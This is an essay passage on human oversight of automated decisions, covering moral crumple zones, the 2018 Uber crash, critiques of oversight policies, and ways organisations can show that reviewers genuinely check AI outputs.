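In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this kind of position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term is closely related to the "liability sponge" described earlier.

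Chiodo and colleagues discuss a fatal 2018 accident involving a self-driving Uber test car. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it detected a pedestrian crossing the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. For about four seconds, the software misclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the human operator 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly a person's reaction time. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, despite the company's poor safety record.

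The operator shared some of the blame. She had been looking down for the last six seconds, allegedly at her phone, and an attentive driver might have seen the pedestrian sooner. But Uber had given her the tedious job of watching a car that rarely needed her, and the software didn't alert her to what it had detected until she could do almost nothing about it. A reviewer could be in a similar position if an agent asks for her approval just before a deadline, or asks her to approve an email it has already sent.

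Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), based on 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He says the policies then do harm, because they make flawed algorithms seem safe enough to adopt and let agencies and vendors blame the human overseer when something goes wrong. He would first require agencies to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit this evidence for public review.

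One reply to Green is that human review sometimes catches errors. For example, people who checked default judgments with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes. But this reply supports part of Green's proposal, since an agency can't know whether its own reviewers will do as well until it tests them.

A law can also require both human oversight and a sound system. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, oversight addresses risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, so in principle a provider can't rely on a reviewer to make up for a defective product. Whether this works depends on enforcement, because a provider may still be tempted to leave a known weakness for the reviewer to catch.

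The third reply is that a responsible person has value even if she doesn't improve accuracy. Someone who has lost a benefit can ask her for reasons and challenge them. This is a strong argument for having a person to appeal to, but a weak one for having someone approve every decision in advance, because a caseworker who clicks "approve" every 15 seconds can't give useful reasons for her decisions.

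### Whether shared work hides who is responsible

Chiodo and colleagues argue that laws should encourage people to work closely with AI systems instead of only approving the results. They distinguish three arrangements. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only stop the process or let it continue. In "endpoint action", the person makes one meaningful choice at the end. In "involved interaction", the person and the system pass work back and forth with no preset limit, as when someone develops a contract with a chatbot over fifty messages.

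They prefer involved interaction because it gives the reviewer more influence and more chances to notice problems, but they claim it brings an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability. The reviewer's answers change what the system does next, and the system's outputs change how the reviewer sees the problem, so it may be impossible to work out who caused an error. Endpoint action makes it easier to connect the result to the person who approved it.

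The example doesn't support the trade-off as stated. In a long exchange, explaining the result and deciding who is responsible both become harder, so neither improves at the expense of the other. The real tension is between how much the person can influence the result and how easily others can trace that influence. *Meaningful human control* takes nearly the opposite view of explanation, arguing that explicit links between human decisions and an AI system's actions make it easier to assign responsibility afterwards.

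Chiodo and colleagues also treat predicting what a system will do as equivalent to explaining what it did. But nobody can predict a chess game from its first move, while anyone with a list of the moves can replay it. Similarly, a saved conversation can show which message introduced a bad clause into the contract. Chiodo and colleagues' concern is still partly justified for long exchanges, because the conversation can't show why the person accepted the clause or what she would have written without the model.

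The argument by Chiodo and colleagues is much weaker when applied to a reviewer-first screen. The radiologist has more influence than someone who only approves the AI's answer, and her saved provisional and final judgments make her contribution clearer. Chiodo and colleagues also deliberately exclude most arrangements with a fixed number of steps from their analysis, so their argument doesn't show that this screen involves a trade-off.

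Courts can also assign responsibility without knowing who caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of British workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament soon changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a worker could recover the full amount from any liable employer. A court could similarly hold a hospital, a software company and a radiologist liable for the same error, although the law would need a rule for dividing the cost.

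### Records that show a real review

An organisation may have to prove that its reviewers are really checking the AI's outputs. Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act (available on EUR-Lex), the EU's AI Office can order companies it supervises to keep the documents it needs to assess their compliance. Organisations can collect several kinds of evidence of this checking, but each can be misleading.

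A locked provisional judgment is one the reviewer can't edit after the model's answer appears, although her final judgment may differ. It is good evidence of what she entered before the screen showed the answer. It doesn't prove that she thought about the case, because she may have typed something arbitrary just to reveal the answer, or already seen the answer in another program. A court may also mistake a quick first impression for a finished opinion. The record should therefore label the judgment as provisional and show what the reviewer had opened before entering it.

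Planted errors test whether reviewers catch mistakes. The ICO suggests a variation called "mystery shopping", in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information, apparently to see whether she stands by her judgment. An organisation that plants errors in live work has to intercept those cases before anyone acts on them. It should also count how often reviewers reject correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

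Small tests give only a rough estimate of an individual reviewer's accuracy. If a reviewer catches 8 of 10 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 49% to 94%. If she catches 40 of 50, the range is about 67% to 89%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, since the people who checked emissions figures caught most of the typing mistakes but missed most errors that required an understanding of the rules. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, they may keep reviewers more alert than usual.

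Time records can reveal reviews that were too fast to be real, such as someone approving a 40-page file four seconds after opening it. They are less useful for judging ordinary reviews, because an expert may recognise an easy case in seconds and a careless reviewer may leave a file open while doing something else. Logs of which pages or images a reviewer opened are more informative, but she can open a page without reading it. If her pay or job depends on these measures, she has a reason to click through pages she doesn't need.

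Override records show when a reviewer departed from the model, and the ICO expects organisations to log the reasons. But the number of overrides doesn't measure their quality. Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 outputs. One reviewer overrides those 50, and another overrides 50 at random. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the second will catch only two or three of the mistakes. An organisation that sets a minimum override rate to prove that its reviewers are independent will encourage random overrides. To judge quality, it has to check a sample of both overrides and agreements against the best available answers.

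A record that protects a reviewer from accusations of rubber-stamping can also help a patient sue her. It might show that a radiologist found no bleeding at 10:02, saw the AI's flag at 10:03 and signed her report unchanged at 10:04. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals keep AI findings permanently with the images, so a patient's lawyer may find the disagreement years later. Deleting these records would make it harder for injured patients to learn what happened, and could look like concealment.

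A better protection is for the radiologist to record why she rejected the flag, such as a streak on the image caused by the patient moving. The hospital should also keep records of how her rejections turn out. Suppose she rejects 200 flags in a year, and 196 are false alarms and 4 are real bleeds. She was right 98% of the time, but only the four bleeds are likely to lead to lawsuits. A jury that sees only one of those four cases could easily conclude that she ignores the software, so her defence may depend on whether the hospital also followed up and recorded the other 196.
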